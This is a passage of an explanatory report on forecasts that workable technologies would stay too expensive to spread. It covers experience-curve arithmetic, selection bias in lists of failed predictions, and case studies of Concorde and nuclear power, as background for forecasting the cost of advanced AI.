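# Predictions that a workable technology would stay too expensive to spread, and what their record says about AI

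## What these predictions claim and how to score them

A *cost-ceiling forecast* is a prediction that a working technology will stay too expensive for wide use, at least until some date. Informed people made such forecasts about the supersonic airliner Concorde, which stayed rare, and about solar panels, which became common. Some people now make the same forecast about advanced AI. They expect the best systems to do what their makers promise but to cost so much to run that only a few states, firms or rich buyers can have them. One way to judge that view is to look at how earlier cost-ceiling forecasts turned out, but this first requires being clear about what such a forecast claims.

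### The form of the forecast

A complete cost-ceiling forecast has three parts: one unit of the technology now costs C, wide use needs a cost below a threshold P, and C will not fall that low by a date T. The *unit cost* C is the cost of making or running one more unit, such as a watt of solar panel, a sequenced genome, a seat on a flight or an answer from an AI model. A forecaster can be wrong about the threshold as easily as about the cost. If buyers will pay more than expected, the technology spreads even though C has hardly changed. Few forecasters state all three parts, and they most often leave out the date.

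Unit cost also differs from *price*, which is what the buyer pays. A patent holder can charge many times the unit cost, and a government can sell below it. If a forecaster mistakes today's price for the unit cost, the forecast may fail without any engineering progress, because a new competitor can shrink the seller's margin.

Cost-ceiling forecasts are easy to confuse with two other kinds of doubt, both of which appear in a list of twenty failed predictions on the news site Quartz. The physicist Lord Kelvin reportedly held that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, a claim that a single flight refutes. The film executive Darryl Zanuck reportedly expected audiences to tire of television, an objection that cheaper sets would not have answered. Someone who makes a cost-ceiling forecast accepts that people would want the technology and that it is *feasible*, meaning that somebody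 has shown it to work at least once at useful performance, whatever the cost. A rough test is to ask whether, if the technology were free, the forecaster would expect it to *spread*, meaning that a large share of those who would benefit would use it. If so, the objection is about cost.

Whether a forecast comes true can depend on the unit used to measure cost. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, point out that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades, though both count as one transistor. This problem is acute for AI. The relevant cost is mostly that of *inference*, which means running a trained model to get answers or work from it, rather than training it. One can track the *fixed-performance price*, the lowest price at which any model available at the time reaches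 a given test score, or the *frontier cost*, the cost of running the best model then available. These can move in opposite directions, so someone who says AI gets cheaper every year and someone who says it gets more expensive may both be right. A third unit, the *human-equivalent hour*, is the amount of AI work that would take a skilled person one hour, so its cost can be compared with wages.

### How unit costs fall

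Anyone who predicts that C will stay above P has to reckon with a pattern that the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright described for aircraft in 1936. Unit cost tends to fall by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, that is, of all the units ever made. This is the *experience curve*, or Wright's law:

C(x) = C1 · x^(−b)

Here C1 is the cost of the first unit, C(x) the cost once producers have made x units, and b a number that sets how fast cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever x was before. The *learning rate*, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is therefore

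learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Some authors include the minus sign in the value of b. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), a guide for estimating what fusion plants will cost, uses Y = aX^b with b below zero, which gives the same curve.

At a learning rate of 20%, about the figure that Our World in Data gives for solar panels, each doubling of total output leaves 80% of the previous cost, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, producers have made 1,024 units and the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of where it began. If the first unit cost $1,000, the 1,024th costs about $107. Another ten doublings would bring the cost down to about $12, but they would take total output past a million units, because each 20% cut requires doubling everything made so far.

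A cost-ceiling forecast can depend heavily on the assumed learning rate. Suppose wide use requires the cost to fall to a tenth of its present level. Running the same arithmetic backwards, we find that cumulative output has to grow about 1,300-fold at a learning rate of 20% and nearly 3.8 million-fold at 10%. Two people who agree about C and P can thus reach opposite conclusions from learning rates that are hard to distinguish in a short run of noisy data.

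It also matters what x includes. A learning curve in the narrow sense follows one product as its makers standardise it and increase output. An experience curve covers a whole category, so it also includes new processes, changes in market structure and new generations of the product. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) draws this distinction for space launch, where a 1% rise in the total payload ever launched went with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram, a learning rate of about 21%. A forecaster who looked at only one rocket would have missed any part of the fall that came from its successors.

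Costs do not always fall. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond note that the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of American nuclear electricity rose. Costs can also fall for decades and then level off at a *cost floor*, a level that physics, biology or input prices keep unit cost from falling below, however much producers make. One way to look for a floor is to examine each part of the cost separately. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for onshore wind in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026). Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980. The rest of the investment, including other equipment, installation and permits, has not become cheaper at all, possibly because bigger turbines are harder to put up. As the turbine's share of the total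 shrinks, the total approaches the cost of the rest. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a single curve fitted to the total would have missed.

There is a rival to the experience curve, which leaves production out altogether. In this rule cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

C(t) = C0 · e^(−mt)

C0 is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and m is the rate of decline. Researchers call this formula a generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

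The two rules agree when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. If x grows as e^(gt), the experience curve gives a steady yearly decline in cost, with m = b · g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, trace this point to a 1979 work by the economist Devendra Sahal. With a 20% learning rate and cumulative output that doubles every two years, cost falls by 20% every two years, or a little under 11% a year, and it is impossible to tell from the costs alone which rule is at work.

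The two rules give different forecasts when growth slows. Suppose the factories in the same example stop expanding, so that yearly output stays level. Total output to date then takes 3.4 years to double, almost seven more to double again, and almost fourteen more to double a third time. Costs would then fall more and more slowly under the experience curve but continue falling at the same yearly rate under the rival rule. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar power's growth to slow, since at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Their median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is $8 per megawatt-hour if the yearly decline continues and $12 to $15 under the experience curve.

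A cost-ceiling forecast depends partly on whether cost falls with production or simply with time. If production drives cost down, a technology that starts out too expensive for almost everyone may stay that way, because it never sells enough units to become cheap. Early buyers who will pay a high price, or a government that pays the difference, can then determine whether it spreads. If cost falls over time regardless of production, for instance because of research done elsewhere, early buyers matter much less. The available data are not enough to tell which is true. Lafond and colleagues warn that falling costs may cause output to rise, since cheaper goods sell more. They also cite work on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

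### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is worth scoring only if it has a named forecaster, a date and a checkable claim. Without a name, readers can't trace the wording or the reason behind it, and "experts once believed" can cover almost anything. The date establishes what the forecaster could have known and how long the forecast has had to prove right or wrong. The claim must specify a cost, a number of users or some other outcome that an opponent could dispute with evidence, so "expensive for the foreseeable future" is too vague to score.

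Forecasts that meet these conditions get one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Correct | The technology had not spread by T, and cost held it back for broadly the reason the forecaster gave |
| Failed | The technology had spread by T |
| Correct for another reason | The technology had not spread by T, but something other than the stated reason held it back |
| Undecided | T lies in the future, or the evidence is too thin or too mixed to settle the matter |

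A forecast that gives only a cost figure is scored against that figure. When a forecast has no deadline, it is scored on the outcome up to the end of 2026. A failure is final, but an open-ended forecast that looks correct today can still fail.

The third verdict matters because a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. An analyst might predict that a new drug will stay rare because its ingredients are expensive. Suppose the ingredients become cheap, but regulators then withdraw the drug over its side effects. The analyst was right that few patients would take it but wrong about why, and anyone who applied the same reasoning about ingredients to the next drug would repeat the mistake.

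### Why lists of bad predictions are a poor sample

Taking the forecasts from one of the many existing collections would save work but overstate how often experts are wrong. The largest collection may be *The Experts Speak*, which its publisher, Penguin Random House, describes as cataloguing a couple of thousand examples of expert misunderstanding and miscalculation. Its editors chose every entry because it was wrong. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings that some invention will stay too expensive, and 900 prove right. Someone who collected only the other 100 would have a book in which the experts are always wrong. The 900 correct warnings leave no anecdotes, because nobody retells the story of a product that stayed too expensive, as predicted.

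The same selection also weakens the lessons people draw. Quartz concludes from its twenty cases that forecasters go wrong by treating existing constraints as permanent. That may be true, but a set of failed predictions cannot show it, because it excludes everyone who expected a constraint to last and was right. Two of the entries, the old promises of jetpacks and flying cars, even count against the conclusion, because in both cases the constraint did last. Practical jetpacks could stay up for only 20 to 30 seconds. A sceptic who said in 1960 that jetpacks would get nowhere would have been right, and so would not appear on the list. Hardly any of the twenty predictions concern cost. The closest is the expectation that the car would remain a luxury.

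Some entries are also invented. The most famous is probably "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers", which the lists attribute to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, in 1943. Nobody has produced a record of Watson saying it, and his biographer Kevin Maney doubts that he did. Maney checked about half a dozen such sayings attributed to famous figures in technology and found only one to be genuine, according to *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005). An IEEE Computer Society biography of Watson labels the line "probably apocryphal".

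In *Our Daily Bleg*, Fred Shapiro, who edits *The Yale Book of Quotations*, could trace the prediction attributed to IBM's Thomas Watson, that only about five computers would sell, no further back than a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions. An older version exists in German. The magazine *Der Spiegel* wrote in 1965 that Watson had put American demand at five machines at most when the first commercial computers appeared in the early 1950s. That timing fits IBM's own explanation, which Shapiro quotes. In April 1953 Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told IBM's stockholders that the company had shown its plans for the IBM 701 to some 20 firms, expecting five orders, and had received 18. The likely source of the legend is therefore an executive describing an estimate that had already proved too low. That estimate covered a single model and set no limit on what computers would cost or how many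 the world would buy.

The popular form of the line attributed to Watson cannot be scored under the conditions above, because it has no traceable speaker and no deadline. The computer engineer Gordon Bell has also pointed out that if Watson had said it in 1943, it would have held for about ten years. Quartz nonetheless opens its article by presenting the line as fact, and doesn't mention that the wording is disputed until the entry itself. Similarly, Scientific American found no evidence that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, ever said that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody, and Gates denies saying it. Invented quotations do more harm to a sample than ordinary errors, because whoever invents one already knows the outcome and can make the speaker as wrong as they like.

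A sounder method is to set the criteria for inclusion before looking at the results. Nagy and colleagues included all 62 technologies for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data on a unit whose function stayed the same. They didn't pick technologies because predictions about them had failed embarrassingly, but their sample still omits products that were discontinued too early to have a ten-year record.

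### The eight groups of forecasts

No comparable register exists of forecasts that a technology would stay too expensive to spread, so this report explains how it chose its cases and draws only modest conclusions from them. It covers eight groups: supersonic airliners, nuclear power, solar panels and batteries, computers, genome sequencing, HIV drugs in poor countries, cultivated meat (animal cells grown in tanks), and earlier predictions about AI itself. Each group had to have forecasts on record that a reader can check, and the set had to include both technologies that spread and technologies that stayed rare.

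These cases can't provide a base rate, meaning the share of all such forecasts that come true, because they were selected so that both outcomes appear. That partly fixed the proportions in advance, so six failures out of eight would reflect the selection as much as the forecasters. The eight groups also aren't independent trials, because they overlap. For example, cheap computing helped make genome sequencing cheap.

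The cases can still help with the narrower problem of finding a *reference class* for advanced AI, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to it for their outcomes to guide a forecast. An AI model is like an airliner in its development cost and like a computer chip in how its makers can improve it, and the two comparisons lead to different forecasts. To choose between them, we need to check which of the past forecasters' reasons held up.

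## Supersonic airliners

Britain and France developed Concorde, an airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound. It carried its first passengers in 1976 and made its last flight in 2003, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). The United States spent nearly a billion dollars on a bigger and faster rival, the supersonic transport (SST), before Congress ended the programme in 1971. Backers of both aircraft expected airlines to buy hundreds. Economists and officials on both sides of the Atlantic doubted that either would be profitable.

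### The sales forecasts and their critics

In 1959 the Supersonic Transport Aircraft Committee, a British body of airlines and manufacturers, forecast a market for 500 long-range supersonic airliners by 1970. The economist Thayer Watkins, a harsh critic of the project, suspects that government engineers made the number up. Kelsey (2023, *When Missions Fail*) found in the government's archives that by the mid-1960s British planners assumed a production run of 150 Concordes, and that the factories in Bristol and Toulouse could build three a month. Richard Wiggs, an opponent of Concorde, recalled 200 to 300 as the usual prediction. He also quoted Sir George Edwards, chairman of Concorde's British maker, who thought in December 1971 that airlines could well need 1,500 Concordes and later versions by the end of the century.

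American forecasts were just as high. In *Statement of James M. Beggs, Under Secretary, Department of Transportation*, Beggs (1970) told a congressional subcommittee that the government projected 500 sales of the American SST and expected to recover its spending on the prototypes by the 300th. If the United States abandoned the SST, Beggs expected its airlines to buy about 300 Concordes by 1990 for $7 billion.

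The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, had reached the opposite view by February 1962, before the two governments signed their agreement. Its officials thought costs were certain to rise and did not believe the aircraft could operate profitably against subsonic jets. People with other loyalties agreed. This matters because finance ministries tend to doubt expensive projects, so the Treasury's view alone might not count for much. Sir Richard Way, the most senior official at the Ministry of Aviation, told the Treasury in 1964 that somebody should have stopped Concorde before the country committed so much to it.

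In the United States, President Kennedy's 1963 proposal for a supersonic transport (SST) relied on market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute. The institute itself had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program", according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of the American project. President Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969. One questioned Concorde's prospects too, citing its noise, short range and high operating cost per seat-mile. The other, by a panel of outside experts, recommended that the government cancel the SST contracts. Nixon's own Council of Economic Advisers objected to "a concentration on white elephants", in a letter that American Heritage quoted, but Nixon went ahead with the program.

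Lord Rothschild, the former Shell research director who ran the British cabinet's policy unit, wrote in November 1971: "Concorde is a commercial disaster. It should never have been started." His unit nonetheless advised ministers to continue, for political reasons. Kelsey found that few British ministers or officials had ever expected a great commercial success. They argued about whether the aircraft industry could survive a cancellation, and whether France would forgive it while Britain was trying to join the European Economic Community. The forecasts of hundreds of sales came mostly from people who wanted to build the aircraft, so they are a poor guide to what informed people believed.

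### Why a supersonic seat cost so much

An aircraft in level flight needs lift equal to its weight, and it cannot produce lift without drag. The *lift-to-drag ratio* is the amount of lift it gets for each unit of drag. Above the speed of sound an aircraft also creates shock waves, which add drag, so the ratio falls. The engines have to overcome the drag over every metre of the flight, which gives a simple formula for fuel use in the cruise:

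F = m · g / (R · η · e)

F is the fuel burned per metre, m the mass of the aircraft, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), R the lift-to-drag ratio, η the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful work, and e the energy in a kilogram of jet fuel, about 43 million joules. The table applies the formula to Concorde and to an early Boeing 747, the jumbo jet that entered service in 1970. The inputs are rounded engineering estimates, so the results are approximate.

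| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Average mass in the cruise | 140 tonnes | 270 tonnes |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.2 | 17 |
| Engine efficiency | 40% | 33% |
| Fuel per kilometre | 11.1 kg | 11.0 kg |
| Seats | 100 | 370 |
| Fuel per seat, London to New York (5,500 km) | 610 kg | 163 kg |

Concorde and the 747 burned almost the same amount of fuel per kilometre, but the 747 had nearly four times as many seats. Concorde's engines were about a fifth more efficient, because at twice the speed of sound the oncoming air reaches them already compressed. This did not make up for its lift-to-drag ratio, which was less than half the 747's, or its aircraft weight per seat, which was nearly twice as high (1,400 kg against 730 kg).

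The cruise figures exclude takeoff and acceleration through the speed of sound, the most wasteful part of the flight. Concorde needed reheat for both, which burns extra fuel in the engine exhaust. *Concorde An Engineering Failure* puts this extra fuel at 15,000 pounds (6,800 kg) or more per flight, or about 68 kg for each of 100 seats.

Supersonic designs also could tolerate little extra weight. Kennedy's proposal called for an aircraft weighing 350,000 pounds with a payload of 35,000. If the structure came out 3,500 pounds too heavy, or 1% of the total, the aircraft would have to give up a tenth of its payload to stay at the same total weight. Boeing ran into this problem with its swinging wing, which needed machinery too heavy to be practical. Its next design weighed 750,000 pounds.

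Speed also made the materials more expensive. Friction with the air heats the skin of a supersonic aircraft, and the American SST was meant to fly too fast for aluminium to withstand the heat. Boeing would have had to use titanium, which costs more and is harder to work. Concorde's designers used aluminium and accepted a lower speed.

Speed should in theory have recovered some of this money by allowing more trips, but Concorde had too few seats and flew too few hours to match a 747's output. At about 2,150 km/h, its 100 seats produced some 215,000 seat-kilometres for each hour in the air, while a 747 flying at 900 km/h produced about 333,000. Wiggs put Concorde's utilisation at a quarter of that of subsonic aircraft, which would leave it with roughly a sixth of the 747's yearly output to cover the cost of buying and maintaining it.

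The short production run also raised the development cost per aircraft. The original estimate for development was £150 million to £170 million. By the end of 1973 it had reached £1,065 million, according to figures the British government gave Parliament (Hansard, 1974). Inflation explains only part of the increase, since the estimate still rose to £575 million in constant 1962 prices. Spread over the 14 aircraft that entered airline service, £1,065 million comes to £76 million each, compared with about £7 million each over 150 aircraft.

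### What Concorde cost and who flew on it

Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including six prototypes and development aircraft, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *When Concorde first took flight*. British Airways and Air France, then both state-owned, flew seven each, and no other airline bought one. In 1968 the technology minister, Tony Benn, told Parliament that the government had "no intention of seeing Concorde sold for less than its production cost" (Hansard, 1968). But Kelsey found that the two national airlines took the aircraft only under heavy pressure, and for less than the planes cost to produce.

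Most travellers could not afford to fly on Concorde. In the late 1990s a return ticket between New York and London cost about $8,000, many times the cheapest fare on a subsonic jet. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and the fleet stopped flying for more than a year. After flights resumed, Air France and British Airways faced weak demand and rising maintenance bills, and retired the aircraft in 2003.

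British Airways said its Concordes made a profit. Wiggs replied that the government had written off most or all of the capital cost, and that the airline relied partly on novelty trips, such as flights to see Santa Claus in Lapland. Both claims can be true, because an airline that gets an aircraft for very little can cover its running costs by selling a few seats at very high prices. But nobody can build a large fleet that way.

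In a 1977 paper, "Two British Errors", the economist David Henderson, who had worked on aviation policy inside the British government, estimated the country's combined loss on Concorde and a British nuclear reactor design at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or around £33 billion in 2023 prices. Henderson called them "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". Kelsey accepts much of Henderson's analysis but disputes the claim that the government learned nothing. In late 1973 the manufacturers asked for another £150 million to develop a quieter Concorde with a longer range, promising at least 130 sales. Officials didn't believe them and held production to 14 aircraft.

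### Whether noise rules were to blame

Supporters of supersonic travel have another explanation for its failure, which is that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. The ban was a response to the sonic boom, a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang along a strip tens of miles wide for the whole supersonic part of a flight. They argue that the ban took away routes such as New York to Los Angeles and kept production runs short, so manufacturers could not lower their costs by building more aircraft. R Street's *Coalition Letter on Prioritizing Supersonic Travel*, which several groups signed in support of a new generation of aircraft, adds that the rule "inadvertently stymied research".

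Many people hated the sonic booms. In 1964 the FAA exposed Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months. More than 15,000 residents complained, almost 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken windows, and by the end only 73% thought they could learn to live with them. The historian David Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that sonic booms were the key to the American programme's defeat in Congress. Even Wiggs, who thought Concorde's operating economics were poor, listed the loss of overland routes among the decisive reasons for its failure.

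But the overland ban does not explain why Concorde did so badly over water. London and New York were rich cities with many business travellers, and Concorde could fly supersonically for most of the way between them. If it had lacked only overland routes, other airlines should have wanted it for the Atlantic, and none did. The Treasury and the Stanford Research Institute also reached their conclusions about a decade before the ban. Beggs told Congress in 1970 that the FAA was already drafting a ban on supersonic flight over populated areas, and he projected 500 American sales in the same statement, so the ban can hardly explain why his forecast was wrong.

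The noise problem was also partly a cost problem, because a design quiet enough to satisfy the public would have made each seat even more expensive. Other things being equal, a heavier aircraft makes a stronger boom. Kennedy's proposal limited the boom to 1.5 pounds per square foot of extra air pressure in the cruise and 2 during acceleration, and compared 2.5 to a close-range thunderclap or explosion. When the swinging wing failed, the FAA could have chosen a smaller, quieter aircraft with worse economics. It chose the 750,000-pound design instead, and an unnamed official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The expected booms were 2 pounds per square foot in the cruise and 3.5 during acceleration, both above the proposal's limits.

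If there had been no ban and the partners had built all 150 Concordes, the 150th would have cost about half as much to build as the 14th, assuming a learning rate of 20%. Development costs would also have been spread over far more aircraft, so airlines would have paid much less for each one. But each Concorde would still have burned nearly four times as much fuel per seat as a 747 because of its drag and weight, which building more of the same design does little to change. Fuel also became much more expensive after the 1973 oil shock.

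The ban is a better explanation for why nobody built a successor. It prohibited flying above a certain speed instead of setting a noise limit, so a quieter aircraft would not have opened any new routes. For about fifty years manufacturers had little reason to pay for research into quieter designs, and nobody knows what that research would have produced.

### The return of supersonic flight

The United States is now moving to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2025 telling the FAA to lift the ban, and on 30 June 2026 the agency proposed replacing it with a noise standard (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). The proposed standards are interim. The White House wants the final version by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*).

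NASA is using an experimental jet, the X-59, to find out how much noise people will accept. Lockheed Martin shaped it to soften the sonic boom. It first flew in October 2025 and first broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time*). By the end of October 2026 it had made more than 40 flights and reached 1.53 times the speed of sound (AIN, 2026, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*). NASA next plans to measure the sound and then test how communities respond to it. The results could support a permanent noise standard, but they will provide little evidence about the cost of a seat because the X-59 carries no passengers.

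The American company Boom Supersonic is trying to build a supersonic airliner called Overture. Its small demonstrator, the XB-1, has achieved Mach cutoff, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). In Mach cutoff, an aircraft flies high enough, and only slightly faster than sound, so that the warmer air below bends the shock wave upward before it reaches the ground. This allows quiet supersonic flight over land, though at well below Overture's top speed.

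Overture itself is much further off. Boom Supersonic first fired the core of a prototype engine on 21 November 2026, in a short run that worked on the second attempt, according to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026). The same core will power a 42-megawatt generator for data centres, which the company plans to sell before it finishes the aircraft engine. Its target for Overture had been 2029, but Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, one of its first customers, said in an interview that "It’s not going to happen in ’29," according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

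### The verdict

The Treasury's 1962 forecast was correct. It gave no deadline, so this report tests it to the end of 2026, and no airline now flies passengers faster than sound. The Treasury was also right about the reason, because Concorde could not compete with subsonic jets unless governments absorbed most of its cost. British Airways' operating profits on Concorde partly contradict the Treasury's wording, but they depended on that subsidy and did not lead to wider use.

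The same forecast about the American SST, that it would stay too expensive to spread, can't be judged right or wrong. Congress cancelled the aircraft before one had flown, partly because of objections to its noise and its economics. The projections of 500 SSTs and 1,500 Concordes failed, but they assumed that the cost problem would be solved, so they don't count as forecasts of this kind.

Overture could succeed commercially without proving the Treasury wrong. It is designed to seat 60 to 80 passengers, cruise at about 1,800 km/h and fly without reheat. A business-class bed on a subsonic jet takes up the floor space of several economy seats, so airlines already burn far more fuel per passenger in business class than in economy. A supersonic aircraft with fares that matched business class might find enough buyers to be profitable while most people kept flying subsonic.

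Cheap fares are much harder to achieve. To match even an early 747's fuel use per seat, a 70-seat aircraft would have to burn about 2.1 kg per kilometre, less than a fifth of what Concorde burned. With engines as efficient as Concorde's, it would need twice Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio and about the same weight per seat as the 747. Modern subsonic jets use less fuel than the early 747, so matching them would be harder still. Permission to fly over land would add routes and perhaps sales, but it would not remove the need for these improvements. Convincing evidence that cheap fares were possible would be fuel and maintenance records from regular airline service, together with fares near economy level on aircraft for which the airline had paid the full cost, including development.

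## Nuclear fission and fusion power

Nuclear power became common in some countries and hardly appeared in others, whereas Concorde stayed rare everywhere. A fission reactor splits the nuclei of heavy atoms, usually uranium, and the heat boils water to drive a turbine, much as in a coal plant. Fusion joins light nuclei, and nobody has yet sold electricity made that way. Informed people have predicted that both would work but cost too much, although the most famous forecast about fission was that its electricity would be almost free.

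### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. In a speech to science writers in New York, he said that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss* dates the speech to 16 September 1954. Strauss did not say which power source would make this possible or when. He added that he was speaking for himself, since a government body should not make predictions.

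Strauss's defenders later argued that he meant fusion, which the AEC was then studying in secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction. He compared such power to water, which was too cheap to meter, and said he hoped to live to see it, but utilities still metered electricity when he died in 1974.

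The comparison with water suggests that Strauss expected household electricity to cost so little to supply that metering it would not be worthwhile. A cheap reactor alone could not have achieved that. Makhijani (2004) calculates in *Atomic Myths, Radioactive Realities* that if nuclear fuel had cost almost nothing, homes and small businesses would still have paid 85% of the cost of their electricity, and the largest industrial users 60%, because most of the money goes on generating equipment and the grid. The president of the utility Cleveland Electric Illuminating called Strauss's phrase "a myth" for much the same reason.

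C. Guy Suits, who directed research at General Electric, called atomic power "expensive power, not cheap power as the public has been led to believe". He thought its economics were unattractive compared with conventional fuels and would probably remain so for a long time. Makhijani dates the statement to 1951, while IEER's *The Nuclear Power Deception* (1999) gives December 1950. His forecast that atomic power would stay too expensive had a clear threshold, the cost of power from coal, but a vague deadline. General Electric later sold reactors, so Suits had no obvious motive to disparage the technology.

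Other insiders agreed with Suits. A 1948 AEC report, written by the physicists Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, among others, warned against "unwarranted optimism". Physics Today's *Commercial Atomic Power* (December 1952) described crowded corridors at an industry conference on atomic energy, but reported that at least one industry spokesman expected cost to remain an obstacle for some time. Four industrial groups, including Bechtel and Dow Chemical, concluded in 1953 that no reactor they could build soon would pay for itself by selling power alone. But a reactor could also make plutonium for bombs. According to Time's *Atomic Furnace*, most cost estimates depended on the plutonium, and a power company could make a profit if the government paid enough for it.

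Time reported Harry Winne, a vice-president of General Electric, as saying that fissionable material would have to sell at $6,000 a pound to compete with soft coal at $4 a ton. The figure follows from the heat each fuel produces. If a reactor split every atom in a pound of uranium-235, it would produce as much heat as about 1,500 tons of coal, which would have cost $6,000. At that price, nuclear fuel costs as much as coal for the same heat, which leaves no savings to pay for a reactor that costs more than a coal boiler.

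Makhijani heads the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), which wants to phase out nuclear power, so it may have picked the gloomiest documents. But Wellock, who works for the regulator, also found that people at the AEC and in the industry were more sober than Strauss. He thinks a former AEC commissioner was probably right to say that nobody took the prediction very seriously.

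### What reactors cost to build

Studies of reactor construction often use the *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if its builders finished it in one night and so paid no interest. They usually give it per kilowatt of generating capacity.

In the early 1960s, American industry and government generally expected nuclear power to become competitive only in the 1970s, according to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*. But between 1963 and 1966, General Electric and Westinghouse offered utilities complete plants at a fixed price. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research says they sold at a loss because they feared a competing technology would otherwise overtake theirs. From 1963 to 1967, utilities ordered about 45% of all the nuclear capacity the United States would eventually build.

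The nuclear advocate Devanney points out that almost all the American plants begun between 1964 and 1968 cost less than $2,000 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars, and that six cost less than $1,000. On these figures, nuclear power briefly matched coal on cost. But where the manufacturer absorbed a loss, the plant cost more than the utility paid. Later plants were much more expensive.

Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman (2007) calculated the cost of electricity from 99 American reactors, including construction, interest, fuel and operation. It ranged from roughly 3 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2004 dollars. Utilities had finished most of the expensive plants in the 1980s after long delays.

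Reactor costs rose even in France, where a single state-owned utility built 58 similar reactors quickly and under stable rules. The utility did not publish each reactor's cost, so Arnulf Grubler (2010) estimated it from yearly investment figures. He found that the real cost per kilowatt had roughly tripled between the first reactors and the last, and called this "negative learning". In 2012 the French national audit office published the utility's own figures, which showed a smaller rise, from about €1,070 per kilowatt for the first plant to €2,060 for the most expensive. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2015) used these data to show that costs fell when the utility repeated a design and rose when it moved to a larger one.

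Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) objected that earlier studies had covered only about a quarter of the world's reactors. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose sharply in the United States, rose more slowly in several other countries, and fell in South Korea, which imported its first reactors and then built one standard design many times. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

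Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight cost leaves out the interest that builds up during a long project, and that including early demonstration reactors made the later trend look better. Both objections to the general conclusion are fair, but they apply less to the Korean result, because South Korea built quickly and its costs fell in the commercial programme. A more serious weakness is that the Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear industry, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

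China is a second example of costs that did not escalate. Shangwei Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* that construction costs there fell by about half in the 2000s and then stayed roughly level. These figures also depend on what state-owned companies disclose. In the United States, by contrast, two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost about $35 billion in total, compared with a first estimate of about $14 billion. The total, which includes interest, is nearly $16,000 per kilowatt.

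### Why the same technology cost so much more in some countries

Thousands of workers assemble a large reactor on site over many years, so a country may build only a few of each design, and the workers may have left for other jobs before the next project starts. According to *Economics of nuclear power plants* (2021), American companies did not start building any reactors between 1979 and 2012. By the time construction began at Vogtle, the industry had lost much of its earlier experience.

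American utilities also kept changing their plant designs. They ordered reactors, often larger than any yet operated, from several manufacturers and hired different firms to design the rest of each plant. Regulators then issued new safety rules during construction, which forced builders to redo finished work. A partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radioactivity but led to many more rules.

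IEER attributes the rise in American nuclear costs in the 1970s and early 1980s to manufacturers no longer selling at a loss, the end of most government subsidies, tighter AEC safety requirements, and a sharp rise in interest rates in 1979. It blames the industry for the safety costs, because companies had sold reactors before solving known problems. Many supporters of nuclear power blame excessive regulation instead. Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that neither explanation accounts for the whole increase. More than half of the American increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering services and supervision. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers on recent projects also got far less done per hour than the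 industry had assumed.

Delay raises costs even when it adds no work. If builders spend an overnight cost K evenly over n years and pay interest at a yearly rate r, the total by opening day is

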